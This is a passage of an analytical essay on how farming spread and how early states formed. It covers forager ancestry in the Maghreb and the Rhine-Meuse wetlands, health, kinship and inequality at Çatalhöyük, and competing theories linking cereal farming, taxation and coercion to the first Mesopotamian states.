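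In the eastern Maghreb (Tunisia and northeastern Algeria), foragers adopted only part of the farming package. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports DNA from nine people, six of whom lived after herding began. People in the village of Doukanet el Khoutifa kept sheep, goats and cattle but grew no crops, and they still ate wild land snails as their ancestors had. Two of the villagers had about 92% local ancestry and 8% from European farmers. Three others had roughly three quarters local ancestry, with most of the rest from the Levant. At one site in Morocco, by contrast, about 80% of the ancestry came from European farmers.

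Lipson and colleagues suggest that fewer farmers came to the eastern Maghreb because it suited crops poorly, and that its foragers had withstood a cold, dry spell about 8,200 years ago better than those in Europe. Both explanations are plausible, but six people are a small sample for a whole region. The evidence for selective adoption comes as much from the animal bones and the absence of crops as from the DNA. Selective adoption is also the clearest sign that the foragers had a choice, because people who were giving way to farmers would have had little reason to take up herding but not crops.

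Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied 112 people who lived in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse between 8500 and 1700 BCE. About half of the local population's ancestry remained forager for some 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe. People hunted, fished and gathered among the rivers and dunes, grew some crops, and turned to more intensive farming only around 3000 BCE, when the plough arrived.

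Olalde and colleagues also inferred that women brought the farmer ancestry. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and all 43 early and middle Neolithic men had Y chromosome types common among foragers. Mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to their children, and 50 of 71 people had types that came from farmers. Women from farming villages must have joined forager communities and perhaps taught them to farm. DNA cannot show whether these women came as willing brides, through exchanges between families, or as captives, so a peaceful explanation for forager survival may overlook a good deal of coercion.

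This arrangement lasted until about 2500 BCE, when groups with mostly steppe ancestry replaced more than four fifths of the local gene pool. People in the wetlands had already begun to farm more intensively, but this did not protect them from replacement.

### Choice, pressure and replacement

Farming spread across most of western and central Europe mainly because farmers replaced foragers. According to Olalde and colleagues, 70 to 100% of the ancestry there came from Anatolian farmers after farming spread. At Derenburg, where the figure is 93%, imitation by foragers can explain only a small part of the early spread. In the Baltic region and the eastern Maghreb, farming spread mostly through imitation by foragers.

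The farmers who moved made small-scale choices that could add up to something like conquest without anybody planning one. A young couple who cleared land in the next valley did not have to want the foragers gone, or know that their great-grandchildren would fill the valley. It was enough that such couples raised more children than the foragers did, as in the Agta example. But the massacres are a reason not to assume that every valley changed hands peacefully.

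Foragers' decisions are harder to interpret because the arrival of farmers changed their options. Dragsholm Man may have preferred bread and beef, or he may have taken up farming because farmers had cleared the forest where his family hunted. His diet and grave would look the same either way. Adopting farming is better evidence of preference where foragers still had plenty of wild food, as they did in the wetlands of the Rhine and Meuse. People there added crops to foraging and kept doing both for well over a thousand years.

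Studies that compare the height and teeth of earlier foragers with those of later farmers may miss foragers who lost their hunting grounds during the transition to farming. Those who left no descendants are also absent from the ancestry of later Europeans.

The gap matters even if every skeleton survives. LaPolice and colleagues assume that farmers could live about 20 times as densely as foragers, so a valley that supports 100 foragers could support 2,000 farmers. In the Malthusian example, a forager's income is 1.00 and a farmer's is 0.83. If farmers fill the valley and all 100 foragers survive on poor land nearby with an income of 0.40, the average for everyone is 0.81, only slightly below the farmers' 0.83. If the foragers starve, the average is 0.83, the same as if they had never lived there.

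## Çatalhöyük, a farming town without visible rulers

The farmers who spread into Europe came mostly from Anatolia. The best-studied Anatolian farming settlement from that era is Çatalhöyük, on the Konya Plain in south-central Turkey. People lived there from about 7100 to 5950 BCE, and left some 2,500 years before the first state arose in Iraq. Residents often levelled old mud-brick houses and built new ones on the same spot, and the rubble became a mound covering 13 hectares, with 21 metres of deposits.

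Twiss, Bogaard and colleagues (2024), in *But some were more equal than others*, describe houses at Çatalhöyük packed so tightly that many residents crossed their neighbours' roofs and climbed down a ladder into a home with no door. Each house had its own hearth and storage space, and people buried their dead under the floor. Archaeologists have uncovered all or part of 197 buildings. They have found no palace or central store, and nothing that looks like a communal building except in the topmost layers.

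### How many people lived there

Claims about crowding at Çatalhöyük depend on a population figure that archaeologists dispute. The usual estimate for the peak, between 6700 and 6500 BCE, is 3,500 to 8,000 people. The archaeologist Craig Cessford reached it by estimating how many collapsed houses the mound contains and dividing them among its levels. After allowing for 20 to 30% open ground and some empty houses, he estimated that 408 to 1,845 houses were in use at one time. With four people in each house, the low count gives 1,632 residents, and with nine, the high count gives 16,605. The usual estimate falls in the middle of that range.

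Bernardini and Schachner (2018), in *Comparing Near Eastern Neolithic Megasites and Southwestern Pueblos*, think Cessford's population estimate for Çatalhöyük is too high. They compare the site with Awat'ovi, a Hopi village in Arizona that covers almost as much ground but is still visible on the surface. Between 70 and 80% of Awat'ovi is open space, and Cessford's method gives it fewer than 2,000 people. Excavators at Çatalhöyük dug mainly on the high points of the mound, where houses had piled up, so they could easily have missed plazas. If three quarters of the ground was open instead of one quarter, Cessford's middle range falls to about 1,200 to 2,700.

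Population estimates also depend on how long people lived in each house. Suppose residents built 1,000 houses over 400 years. If they lived in each for 100 years, 250 were in use at once, but if they lived in each for 50 years, only 125 were. Twiss and colleagues put the typical span between 50 and 100 years, so this assumption alone can double or halve the estimate. In a conference paper, *How Many People Lived in Early Villages?*, Ian Kuijt and Arkadiusz Marciniak used new estimates of house lifespans and arrived at 1,200 to 1,800 people. They lowered this in *How Many People Lived in the World’s Earliest Villages?* (2023) to 600 to 800 before 6500 BCE and 200 to 400 afterwards, and repeated the 600 to 800 for the peak in a journal article with the same title (2024). The old range is probably too high, but the new estimate is not yet firm, since it fell by about half between papers.

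The population estimate also affects how surprising the lack of rulers is. Bernardini and Schachner note that settlements of more than about 2,500 people almost always have formal leaders. A leaderless Çatalhöyük of 8,000 would be a great exception, while one of 800 would be an ordinary large village. Bleda Düring tried to reconcile the higher figure with the lack of rulers by proposing that the site was really 25 to 50 neighbourhoods of 200 to 300 people, each running its own affairs. Bernardini and Schachner reply that the known examples of such neighbourhoods are nearly all in states, where laws, markets and police help run the settlements.

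### Infection, teeth and work

*Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle* (Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues, 2019) combines results from 470 complete skeletons and parts of 272 more, and divides the occupation into three phases. The table shows two of its health measures alongside the rival population estimates.

| | Early, 7100–6700 BCE | Middle, 6700–6500 | Late, 6500–5950 |
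|---|---|---|---|
| Population, high estimate | small but growing | 3,500–8,000 | much reduced |
| Population, low estimate | 600–800 | 600–800 | 200–400 |
| Signs of bone infection | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| Tooth decay, women | 10.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Tooth decay, men | 9.7% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

Tooth decay reflects diet. The residents ate bread and porridge made from wheat and other cereals throughout, and their rate of decay hardly changed as the population rose and fell. Larsen and colleagues infer from women's higher rate of decay that women ate somewhat more plant food than men. But the gap is small and reverses in the Late phase, and chemical traces of diet in the bones are nearly the same for both sexes.

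Larsen and colleagues attribute bone infection largely to crowding, which fits the drop in infection after 6500 BCE, when many people moved away, but not the earlier drop. On the high population estimate, infection became less common while a small settlement grew into one of thousands, and on the low estimate the population was the same in both phases. Dirt is a better candidate for the high early rate. Residents replastered their walls and floors with white clay and kept them free of debris, but microscopic study of the floors has found human and animal dung, and soil samples contain parasite eggs. Animal pens, latrines and rubbish heaps stood beside the houses. Those conditions came with settled life and herding, and a village of a few hundred could have had them as easily as a town.

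Diet may also have contributed to the later improvement. Heavy nitrogen in the bones increased over time and peaked in the Late phase, when infection was lowest. People were probably eating more meat or milk by then, mostly from sheep and goats. No skeleton has signs of tuberculosis or leprosy, although most epidemic diseases kill without marking bone.

Almost everyone at Çatalhöyük had enamel defects on the canine teeth, compared with 80% of the maize farmers at Dickson Mounds. By this count, the town would be one of the sicklier places on record, yet its adults were of normal height for Neolithic people and its children grew much as well-nourished modern children do. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* reports that the defects at Çatalhöyük were mostly short in duration and less severe than those of Ice Age foragers or medieval people, which helps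 explain the contrast. It measures severity by comparing a defect's depth with that of the normal growth lines, which are unusually deep in these teeth. Some of the defects are among the deepest in the sample in absolute terms, so the finding of lower severity depends on accepting that correction.

Work became harder. Walking and running bend the thigh bone more from front to back than from side to side, and bone thickens where it bears the most strain, so a shaft that is strong from front to back suggests long distances on foot. At Çatalhöyük, the ratio of front-to-back strength to side-to-side strength rose from phase to phase, in children as well as adults. The chemistry of the sheep's bones and the wear on their teeth suggest that they ranged further too. Larsen and colleagues think herders walked further as the climate dried and people used up the resources near the town. Twiss and colleagues,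 citing other work from the same project, put the heaviest labour in the Middle phase instead. Both groups agree that people worked harder in the Middle phase than in the Early one.

Larsen and colleagues summarise all this as increasing costs to the residents. That fairly describes the walking and lifting, but over the same period infection fell by more than two fifths and tooth decay did not change.

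### Head wounds

Of 93 skulls from Çatalhöyük, 25 have healed dents from blows. The dents match the shape of hard clay balls found in large numbers in houses and elsewhere, which people may have thrown with slings. The count includes only healed wounds, so it leaves out anyone who died of a blow.

Twelve of the 25 injured people had been hit more than once, some as many as five times. If the blows had fallen at random, only about four people would have been hit more than once. So either the same people were attacked repeatedly, or a few people kept getting into fights. Women had some of the highest numbers of repeated injuries, mostly on the top and back of the head, so they were probably facing away from their attackers.

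Injuries seem to have been most common in the Middle phase. Larsen and colleagues link them to crowding but grant that crowding alone cannot explain the pattern. The link is even weaker if, as Kuijt and Marciniak argue, the population did not grow between the first two phases. *Violence trends in the ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (2023), which covers more than 3,500 skeletons, finds that violence in the region peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, more than a thousand years after people had left the mound.

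### Households and daughters

*Female lineages and changing kinship patterns in Neolithic Çatalhöyük* (2025) analyzes ancient DNA from 131 people from 35 houses. In every period, the family ties among the dead of one house ran mainly through mothers. Daughters stayed connected to the house an estimated 70 to 100% of the time, while grown sons may have moved away. The DNA overturns Larsen and colleagues' inference from tooth shapes that women moved in with their husbands' families, and qualifies their inference that people buried in the same house were mostly unrelated. People also placed about five times as many gifts in the graves of girls as in those of boys.

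In the early centuries, people buried in the same house often belonged to one extended family. Later they were less closely related, and some houses contain newborns who were not kin to one another but whose mothers had eaten similar food. Fostering or something like adoption would explain this. The female line stayed important for about a thousand years, even as blood ties mattered less.

James Mellaart, who first excavated the site in the 1960s, found many female figurines there, and people long debated whether they were signs of a mother goddess and of rule by women. The DNA does not settle the debate, because a daughter who stays in her mother's house need not own it or decide anything in it. Guyon, Heyer and Chaix (2025) make a similar point about men in *Was descent in Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe patrilineal or bilateral?* They simulated several kinship systems and found that the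 burials from most of the European sites fit a custom of men staying in the community where they were born, but do not support the claim that descent ran through men alone. Some women at Çatalhöyük had repeated head wounds, which is a reason not to assume that living near their mothers kept them safe.

### How equal the houses were

Twiss and colleagues compared 20 well-excavated houses. Basic food seems to have been available to everyone. In a wider set of 48 buildings, every building with at least five plant samples contained cereals, pulses, and fruits or nuts. But other things varied a great deal, as these five houses from the same neighbourhood in the Middle phase show.

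| House | Storage rooms (m²) | Grinding tools | People buried | Imported shells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 29.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 131 | 15.7 | 0 | 41 | 575 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 0 | 60 | 85 |
| 77 | 7.9 | 12 | 39 | 223 |
| 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A Gini coefficient is 0 when every household has the same amount and 1 when one household has everything. For the nine houses that Twiss and colleagues list from this neighbourhood, the simplest formula gives 0.71 for imported shells and 0.48 for burials. It gives 0.44 for storage, excluding one house without a complete plan.

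These differences are large, but the same house does not lead on every measure. House 59 has by far the most storage, with a single burial and no shells, while house 77 is rich in nearly everything except storage. A ruling family should be ahead on most measures. House 77 also burned, and its neighbours may have put some of the grinding stones there as offerings when it went out of use. Residents did single out some of the dead. In one Middle-phase house, they placed a skull with a forehead covered in red pigment in a basket and buried it beside a marble mace head and unused obsidian points. But according to *Mobility and kinship in the world’s first village societies*, people who had grown up elsewhere got the same burials as locals, so newcomers do not seem to have formed a lower class.

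Differences between houses in storage and grinding capacity were widest in the Middle phase and then shrank, though imported shells and wall paintings remained unevenly spread. This trend is tentative because the Early sample is only four houses and the Late sample is three successive houses on one plot. Twiss and colleagues also left out the settlement's last centuries, after about 6300 BCE. The dense clusters of houses ended in that period, according to *Variable kinship patterns in Neolithic Anatolia revealed by ancient genomes*. If equality broke down at Çatalhöyük, it may have done so then.

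Twiss and colleagues suggest that the way people farmed limited inequality. There is no solid evidence that they used animals to pull ploughs, so a household's harvest depended on how many workers it had. A household with many workers loses that advantage when children leave or helpers fall out with the family. Once oxen can work far more ground than people can by hand, land becomes scarcer than labour, and parents can pass land on to their children.

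### Poor health without a ruling class

Childhood illness, infected bones, decayed teeth and long days of walking were common at Çatalhöyük, although nobody there seems to have collected taxes or commanded labour. These problems came from eating cereals, living beside sheep and dung, and using distant pasture. Farming could therefore strain the body without a state, so poor health in a cemetery is not evidence that the people buried there had rulers. The loss of autonomy under early states needs a separate explanation.

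Households can coerce their members without leaving evidence like a palace, so the absence of rulers did not mean that everyone was free. Excavators may also have missed signs of control. Bernardini and Schachner point out that surface scraping exposed the foundations of a possible public building and burned rubbish that may mark a large open space. Roofs, where much of daily life took place, rarely survive.

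We also cannot measure how much farming harmed health from Çatalhöyük alone. Its residents grew crops from the beginning, so its burials, unlike those at Dickson Mounds, include no earlier foragers to compare them with. It has no close neighbours for comparison either. Archaeologists searched 1,000 square kilometres around the mound and found only small sites, mostly older, and the nearest village that may have been occupied at the same time is 60 km away. Burials of people who foraged on the Konya Plain shortly before farming arrived would be a better baseline than skeletons from Illinois or the Danube.

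## Grain, taxes and the first states of Mesopotamia

People at Çatalhöyük grew cereals for more than a thousand years, apparently without paying tax to anyone. By about 3300 BCE, officials at Uruk, a city in southern Iraq, were recording barley, animals and workers on clay tablets. In *Against the Grain*, Scott tries to explain how farmers came to have rulers, without assuming that the farmers wanted them.

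Scott argues that states did not create civilisation. Farming, towns and irrigation all existed in Mesopotamia before the first states, by which he means territories with walls, tax collection and officials. He also rejects the old theory that people had to submit to a government because they depended on great canals for food. The first large settlements stood in wetlands, and their people ate far more marsh food than grain.

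*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) reports six known settlements on the southern plain from about 5500 BCE, 54 from a thousand years later and 511 from a thousand years after that. Much of the plain was under water until about 3500 BCE, when the sea level fell, rain became scarcer and the marshes dried out. People then had fewer wild foods and had to live close to the rivers, where Scott thinks rulers could get hold of them more easily.

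### Why grain is easy to tax

Scott next argues that cereals are especially well suited to taxation. Wheat and barley ripen above ground and at roughly the same time, so an official can look over a field, estimate the harvest and return for the tax when the farmer has cut it. Grain can also be divided into any quantity, keeps for years, travels well by boat and makes a convenient ration for soldiers and labourers. Other crops have some of these qualities, but in Scott's view only cereals have all of them.

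Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes James C. Scott's question about why history has no "lentil states", chickpea states or potato states, although people domesticated those crops too. Lentils keep as well as wheat, but many legumes bear for weeks, so a family can pick and eat them as they ripen, and the year's food is never gathered all at once. Farmers can leave potatoes and cassava in the ground until they want them, so a tax collector would have to dig them up.

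Scott uses "legibility" for how easily a state can see, count and record people and what they produce. Appropriability is how easily someone can seize or tax a crop. The two overlap, but a crop can be legible without being easy to appropriate. Anyone can count the plants in a cassava field, but the roots rot soon after harvest, so a collector can do little with them. Cattle are easy to count and to take, but keeping them requires a lot of resources. Grain is both legible and easy to appropriate.

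Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, so they have roughly a third as many calories per kilogram as grain. Feeding 1,000 soldiers and scribes 2,000 calories a day for a year takes about 210 tonnes of grain or more than 650 tonnes of tubers, and someone would have to deliver the tubers fresh all year round.

Slate Star Codex summarizes Scott as concluding that intensive grain farming suited states better than it suited the farmers they ruled, and compares the wheat field to the planned forests and cities of modern governments. That conclusion can't apply to the first farmers, who had no state. It might explain why people later depended so heavily on cereals when they could have kept a broader mix of foods.

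### Tablets, captives and walls

The evidence that writing began as bookkeeping is strong. Nearly all the earliest tablets from Uruk are accounts, and most of the rest are word lists that scribes used for training. Stories, hymns and royal inscriptions came centuries later. Archaeologists have also found huge numbers of crude, mass-produced bowls at Uruk, which may have held standard rations of barley.

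The richest records of labour come from Ur III, the kingdom that ruled southern Iraq from the city of Ur for about a century before 2000 BCE. Its scribes issued barley according to sex and age, commonly about 60 litres a month for a man and half as much for a woman. They set the number of workdays a foreman's team owed, subtracted the work it had done and carried any shortfall into the next year's account. They tracked people in this detail whatever their legal status.

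Early Mesopotamian tablets show that officials commanded a great deal of labour, but they don't give a reliable proportion of unfree people. At Uruk, the sign for a slave woman combined the signs for "woman" and "mountain", which suggests that many slaves were captives from the highlands. Scott argues that early states always needed captives, because many residents of their crowded cities died of disease and others ran away. But the Ur III accounts use the same words for many kinds of dependent worker, including slaves and people who owed the state labour for part of the year and spent the rest with their families.

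Rulers worried enough about flight to write laws about it. The laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, set the death penalty for sheltering a runaway slave and a reward of two shekels of silver for returning one. But these laws protected slave owners and date from some 1,500 years after the first Uruk tablets, so they are weak evidence that the first states held ordinary farmers in place.

Scott thinks that walls served to keep taxpayers in as well as enemies out. The kings of Ur III built a long wall across the plain, and the name King Shu-Sin gave it refers to keeping the Tidnum, a people of the steppe, at a distance. The wall would also have slowed runaways, and a king might not advertise a wall against his own subjects, but defence is the only stated purpose.

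| Step in Scott's argument | Texts | Archaeology | What he infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain suited tax collectors | Accounts in barley | Stores and ration bowls | Other crops produced no states because collectors could not tax them |
| Writing served taxation | Uruk accounts | – | Rulers needed writing in order to govern |
| States relied on bound workers | Signs for foreign slaves, Ur III labour accounts | Little, since captives are hard to identify | A large proportion of people were unfree |
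| States stopped people leaving | Laws on runaways, mostly later | City and frontier walls | Walls also held taxpayers in |
| Collapse relieved many people | Laments by scribes | Abandoned centres, scattered villages | People who left lived better |

### Collapse and Scott's critics

The last row of the table is the weakest. Scott uses "collapse" for a state breaking up into smaller communities, and in a passage headed "Praising Collapse" he argues that this was often good for the people concerned. They escaped taxes, forced labour and crowd disease, and some went back to herding or foraging. If a city lost only its palace, the ruins that archaeologists treat as a tragedy may mark an improvement.

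The surviving texts give the opposite impression. Sumerian poets wrote laments about the fall of Ur that describe famine and unburied corpses. Scribes depended on palaces and had reason to mourn them, but that doesn't mean they invented the famine. The kingdom also fell amid invasion, and farmers who relied on canals could not leave a broken irrigation system and eat as before. Skeletons from villages before and after a collapse could settle some of this, if archaeologists had enough that were securely dated. For now, Scott's claim is useful mainly as a correction to the habit of judging a society by its monuments.

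The historian Samuel Moyn praised Scott's book but thought Scott had never properly defended the equality he attributes to people without states. He also argued that the values Scott uses to condemn early states, such as liberty and equality, owe much to the stability that later states provided. Moyn may be right about where these values come from, but a captive weaver at Uruk could want to go home without a modern theory of liberty. Moyn's better point is that the long gap between the first crops and the first states undermines Scott's own case. What states did later is not a good reason to regret the start of farming.

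### Cereals against roots and tubers

Economists can test Scott's claim about grain because much of the world lives on roots and tubers. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) compare his explanation with the older one from Childe and Diamond, in which better farming produced a surplus that then fed rulers. They object that, under the Malthusian mechanism, no surplus would last long enough to attract a ruler, and argue instead that the elite creates the surplus by taxing.

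In the earlier Malthusian example, once farming had doubled A, the population settled at 4 units, with an income of 1 each. If a ruler then takes 20% of every harvest, farmers keep only 0.8 each. Deaths exceed births, and the population falls until the harvest per farmer reaches 1.25, of which they keep 1. At that point, 2.56 units of farmers produce 3.2 units of food and hand over 0.64. The ruler can use this food to feed soldiers and scribes, even though the village had no surplus before the tax.

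In the long run the tax changes the number of farmers but not their income. It harms the generations who go hungry while the population shrinks, and anyone who loses their freedom. But if bandits were already stealing 30% of the harvest, they would hold the farming population at 1.96 units, and a ruler who stopped them and charged 20% would let it grow by almost a third. Mayshar and colleagues build a model along these lines, in which farmers are better off under a selfish ruler than under no ruler at all. Their theory shares Scott's premise about grain but does not depend on his gloomy view of the state.

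The main test uses 1,248 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the anthropologist George Murdock's database of preindustrial societies, each graded on a five-step scale from no authority above the local community to a large state. Among the societies that farm, about 65% live mainly on cereals and 26% on roots or tubers.

Societies that grow cereals average 0.7 steps higher on the hierarchy scale, but this alone proves little, because rulers may have made people grow cereals. Mayshar and colleagues therefore use climate, which affects the choice of crop and which no ruler could have changed. From climate data, they calculate how many calories a hectare of rain-fed land farmed with simple methods could yield in cereals and in roots or tubers, and take the difference. Where this cereal advantage is one standard deviation larger, people are about 20 percentage points more likely to rely on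 cereals, and the society stands 0.27 steps higher. If climate affects hierarchy only through the choice of crop, the effect of growing cereals is roughly 0.27 divided by 0.20, or about 1.3 steps. Their full estimates are mostly near one step, about the distance from a large chiefdom to a state. Once they account for the cereal advantage, the general productivity of the land has no clear effect.

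I find the first result more convincing than the second. Land that is good for wheat is usually good land, so the cereal advantage and land productivity are correlated at nearly 0.8. Only about a third of the variation in one is independent of the other, which makes their effects difficult to separate, and a modest error in measuring productivity could make it look irrelevant. The assumption that climate works only through crops is also doubtful, because the tropical climates that suit tubers also favor malaria and other diseases. Mayshar and colleagues still find an effect of cereals after controlling for many such factors. But 94% of their societies date from the nineteenth century or the first half of the twentieth, and by then most had lived near states for a long time.

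"The Origin of the State: Land Productivity or Appropriability?" uses the wild relatives of crops as evidence of what people in a place could have domesticated. It divides the land surface into squares of one degree on each side and looks for Old World cities founded before 400 CE. Such cities appear in 21% of the squares that had wild relatives of cereals but none of roots or tubers, compared with 1.3% of the other squares. The paper also counts archaeological sites from before and after farming began. Traces of settlement increased only where farming probably began with cereals.

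Another test uses the exchange of crops after Columbus. Before 1500 the Americas had maize but no other major cereal, and the Old World had yams but no potatoes or cassava. The exchange changed the cereal advantage almost everywhere. Mayshar and colleagues follow 151 present-day countries from 1000 to 1950 and find that hierarchy changed with the cereal advantage, while changes in land productivity made no clear difference. However, most of the effect appears during the sixteenth century, and they say that European and African farmers took up American crops only in the seventeenth. The sixteenth-century change is therefore hard to attribute to new crops outside the Americas, and in the Americas wheat arrived together with conquest, which could also have changed hierarchy. When they leave out the periods in which a territory was a colony, the effect shrinks by about a third but remains.

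Two of their case studies illustrate the mechanism. The sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century, and harvests, population and pig feasts all grew, but the highlands stayed divided among small warring groups. In central Africa, the Bushong took up maize and became a kingdom, while the Lele, across the river in the same environment, avoided cereals and had no king. The Bushong case also illustrates the problem of deciding which came first, the crop or the political change, because a leader promoted maize. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson cite the same case as evidence that politics came first.

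Farmers do seem to notice how easily a crop can be taken from them. In Malawi, women who live alone often prefer bitter, poisonous kinds of cassava that take far more work to prepare, because thieves leave them alone. Similarly, Scott argues that hill peoples in Southeast Asia grew roots and moved their fields partly to stay out of reach of the rice-growing states in the valleys. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar says productive root crops are a "curse of plenty" because they prevented states and held back economic development. Scott would call the same crops an escape. They disagree about whether a state is worth having, which data on cassava can't settle.

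### Which came first

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) record whether each of 868 cultures had a state, grain, intensive farming, taxes and writing. They use a family tree of the cultures' languages to study the order in which these arose.

A language family tree can show which of two traits came first, even without dates. Suppose two cultures with closely related languages both grow grain, but only one has a state. The simplest history is that their common ancestor grew grain and one branch later acquired a state. If researchers find many such pairs, and few in which both cultures have states but only one grows grain, then grain probably came first. Opie and Atkinson use a statistical version of this reasoning, weighting a vast number of possible histories by how well each fits the cultures on record.

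Grain most likely came before states, and cultures that grew grain were more likely to develop taxation later. Writing tended to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, and states that had writing kept it. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. This is a problem for the surplus theory, because rulers may often have initiated the ploughing and irrigation that were supposed to produce the surplus.

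Opie and Atkinson warn that their causal reading depends on the model's assumptions and that some of the samples are small. Their method also suits language better than writing or tax systems. Language mostly passes from parents to children, while writing and tax systems spread easily between neighbours who speak unrelated languages, and an empire can impose its language and its taxes in the same decade. Most states on a language tree also had older states next door, while the first states in Mesopotamia had none to copy. But the results agree with those of Mayshar and colleagues on the most important point, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

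### Rivers that changed course

Neither study shows what the first rulers did for people. Allen and colleagues try to find out by studying sudden changes in the courses of the Euphrates and the Tigris, which have happened six times since 5000 BCE. When heavy rain fell far upstream, in Turkey and Syria, the water broke through the banks and settled into a new bed within weeks. The shift they study most closely happened around 2850 BCE.

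When a river moves away from farmland, farmers must either abandon the land or dig canals too long for one community to manage. The dry land also has no crops for anyone to seize. New states should therefore appear where the river left if people formed governments to organise shared work, or where the water still ran if elites formed them to seize crops.

Allen and colleagues divide the southern plain into five-kilometre squares and record what archaeologists have found in each over five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They compare squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water stayed the same, before and after the river shifted. Both kinds of square had followed similar trends before the shift. Squares that lost their river became 13 percentage points more likely to belong to a state, against an average of 6%, and the whole increase came from new states rather than the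 expansion of older ones. Canals became 40% more likely. The nearest city became 10 percentage points more likely to build a defensive wall, against an average of 13%, and twice as likely to have tablets that record tribute.

Allen and colleagues also analysed 5,885 tablets. As states formed, government records mentioned the heads of extended families, or lineages, more often, and the word *lugal* (king) appeared for the first time. They conclude that a king was something like the head of a lineage of lineages. He settled disputes and coordinated work on the canals, which the families dug, but he had no enforceable direct authority over individuals.

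This study is the best evidence for a cooperative origin of states, but it can't explain Uruk, which had large public buildings by about 3900 BCE and clay accounts by 3300, well before the river moved in 2850. The study is about why more states formed in a region where people already knew what a state was. Some of the villages that lost their water may have copied Uruk or feared it.

The test also assumes that dry land gives a ruler nothing to seize. That is true when the river first shifts away, but a canal gives a ruler something to control. Nobody could cut off the water when each village drew it from the river. Once thirty villages depend on one canal, whoever controls its intake can threaten all of them, so the tribute in the tablets could be either a maintenance fee or extortion. Evidence that lineages ran the work themselves counts against extortion, at least for the early centuries,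 but the tablets come from officials, who would have called the tribute a contribution either way.

### Inequality after farming

If grain brought rulers, and rulers took what they could, inequality should have risen wherever people came to depend on cereals. *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, a working paper by Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur (2026), uses 1,173 archaeological sites for which researchers have calculated a Gini coefficient from house sizes. It sorts the sites into three stages. At foraging sites, people did not commonly grow plants. Farming sites count as "expansion" if no other known settlement of the time lay within 50 km, and as "encroachment" if one did, on the assumption that land was scarce by then.

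| Region | Foraging sites | Expansion sites | Encroachment sites | Average Gini | Path of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Asia and Europe | 26 | 292 | 157 | 0.31 | Rises at each stage |
| North America | 74 | 111 | 93 | 0.23 | Nearly flat |
| Mesoamerica and South America | 6 | 53 | 150 | 0.42 and 0.33 | Rises, then falls part of the way back |
| East and South Asia | 47 | 33 | 95 | 0.23 and 0.32 | Rises, then falls below the foraging level |

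Africa and Oceania have only 39 sites between them, too few to show a trend. The low starting point in Mesoamerica and South America is based on six foraging sites, so the rise there is uncertain. Archaeologists have also searched some regions much more thoroughly than others, which affects whether a site has a known neighbour within 50 km. House size is an imperfect guide to wealth, as the storerooms and shells of Çatalhöyük showed.

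The contrast between regions is still informative, because people in all four grew cereals. People in East Asia grew rice and millet and formed one of the six pristine states, yet their houses were on average much more equal than those in Mesoamerica, where people lived on maize.

Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur explain differences in inequality by how much an elite needed its workers. In their model, the elite controls the harvest and shares some of it only because better-fed workers have more children. Those children are useful first as foragers, then as settlers on new land, and finally as soldiers. Inequality in the model is inversely proportional to the percentage gain in output from 1% more workers.

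For example, suppose that gain is 0.7% under foraging and 0.5% for farm work alone, and that extra people also help the society win land. With suitable values, the total gain might be 0.6% during expansion. Once land is scarce, it might be 0.65% with two rival societies and 0.77% with ten. Compared with foraging, inequality would be 17% higher during expansion. It would end 8% higher with two rivals and 9% lower with ten, because a ruler with many enemies has to keep potential soldiers alive. However, in the model, the extra children of well-fed workers eventually lower income per head.

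The model can produce any path the data might show. Hernandez-Lagos and Le Fur chose the settings for each region after seeing that region's path, and they call their regional histories tentative. A fair test would be to measure the number of rival societies first and then use it to predict inequality.

### Coercion or public goods

The two accounts of the early state rely on much of the same evidence. Allen and colleagues count a city wall as a service to the people inside it and treat tribute as payment for a canal, while Scott suspects that the wall confined people and treats tribute as plunder. To decide between the accounts, archaeologists would need to know whether people moved towards new states or away from them, and whether their health changed when they did.

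The two accounts also describe different centuries. The evidence for cooperation is strongest around 2850 BCE, whereas the detailed labour accounts belong to Ur III, more than 700 years later. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *the birth of city states and government itself* (2017), Scott thinks it likely that people at first pooled grain and worked together voluntarily, and that more coercive rulers later used the stores and habits of supervision they had created. Allen and colleagues, who favour the cooperative account, allow for nearly the same change, since a government needs some power of enforcement and can later turn that power on its subjects. On this view, an oppressive state could develop without anyone choosing it, because farmers chose a canal or a shared granary and their descendants found it difficult to leave.

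Whether people could leave may matter as much as what they grew. ggd.world's *The Origins of States* describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who argue that states arose most readily where the land was rich and the alternatives nearby were poor, and that neither the type of crop nor an elite's ambitions explains them. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro made a similar argument about Peru in 1970. Desert, mountains and sea kept defeated villagers there from leaving, while people in the Amazon could move on. Mayshar and colleagues answer that the Peruvian valleys grew maize and the Amazon grew tubers. Southern Iraq had cereals, canals and a surrounding desert, so its history can't show which explanation is right.

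The blogger at ggd.world objects that contrasting cooperation with compulsion leaves out slaves and concubines. The objection also applies to Allen and colleagues. Every man in an assembly of lineage heads could agree voluntarily, and the agreement could still bind women, captives and junior relatives who had no part in it.

War could have helped form the first states through both protection and conquest. Stored grain attracts raiders, so farmers have a reason to pay for protection, and a victor can collect a harvest every year. *What drove the rise of civilizations?* (Spinney, 2025), a feature in *Nature*, was headlined with the answer that a decades-long quest "points to warfare". If that is right, grain worth stealing was part of the reason for the wars.

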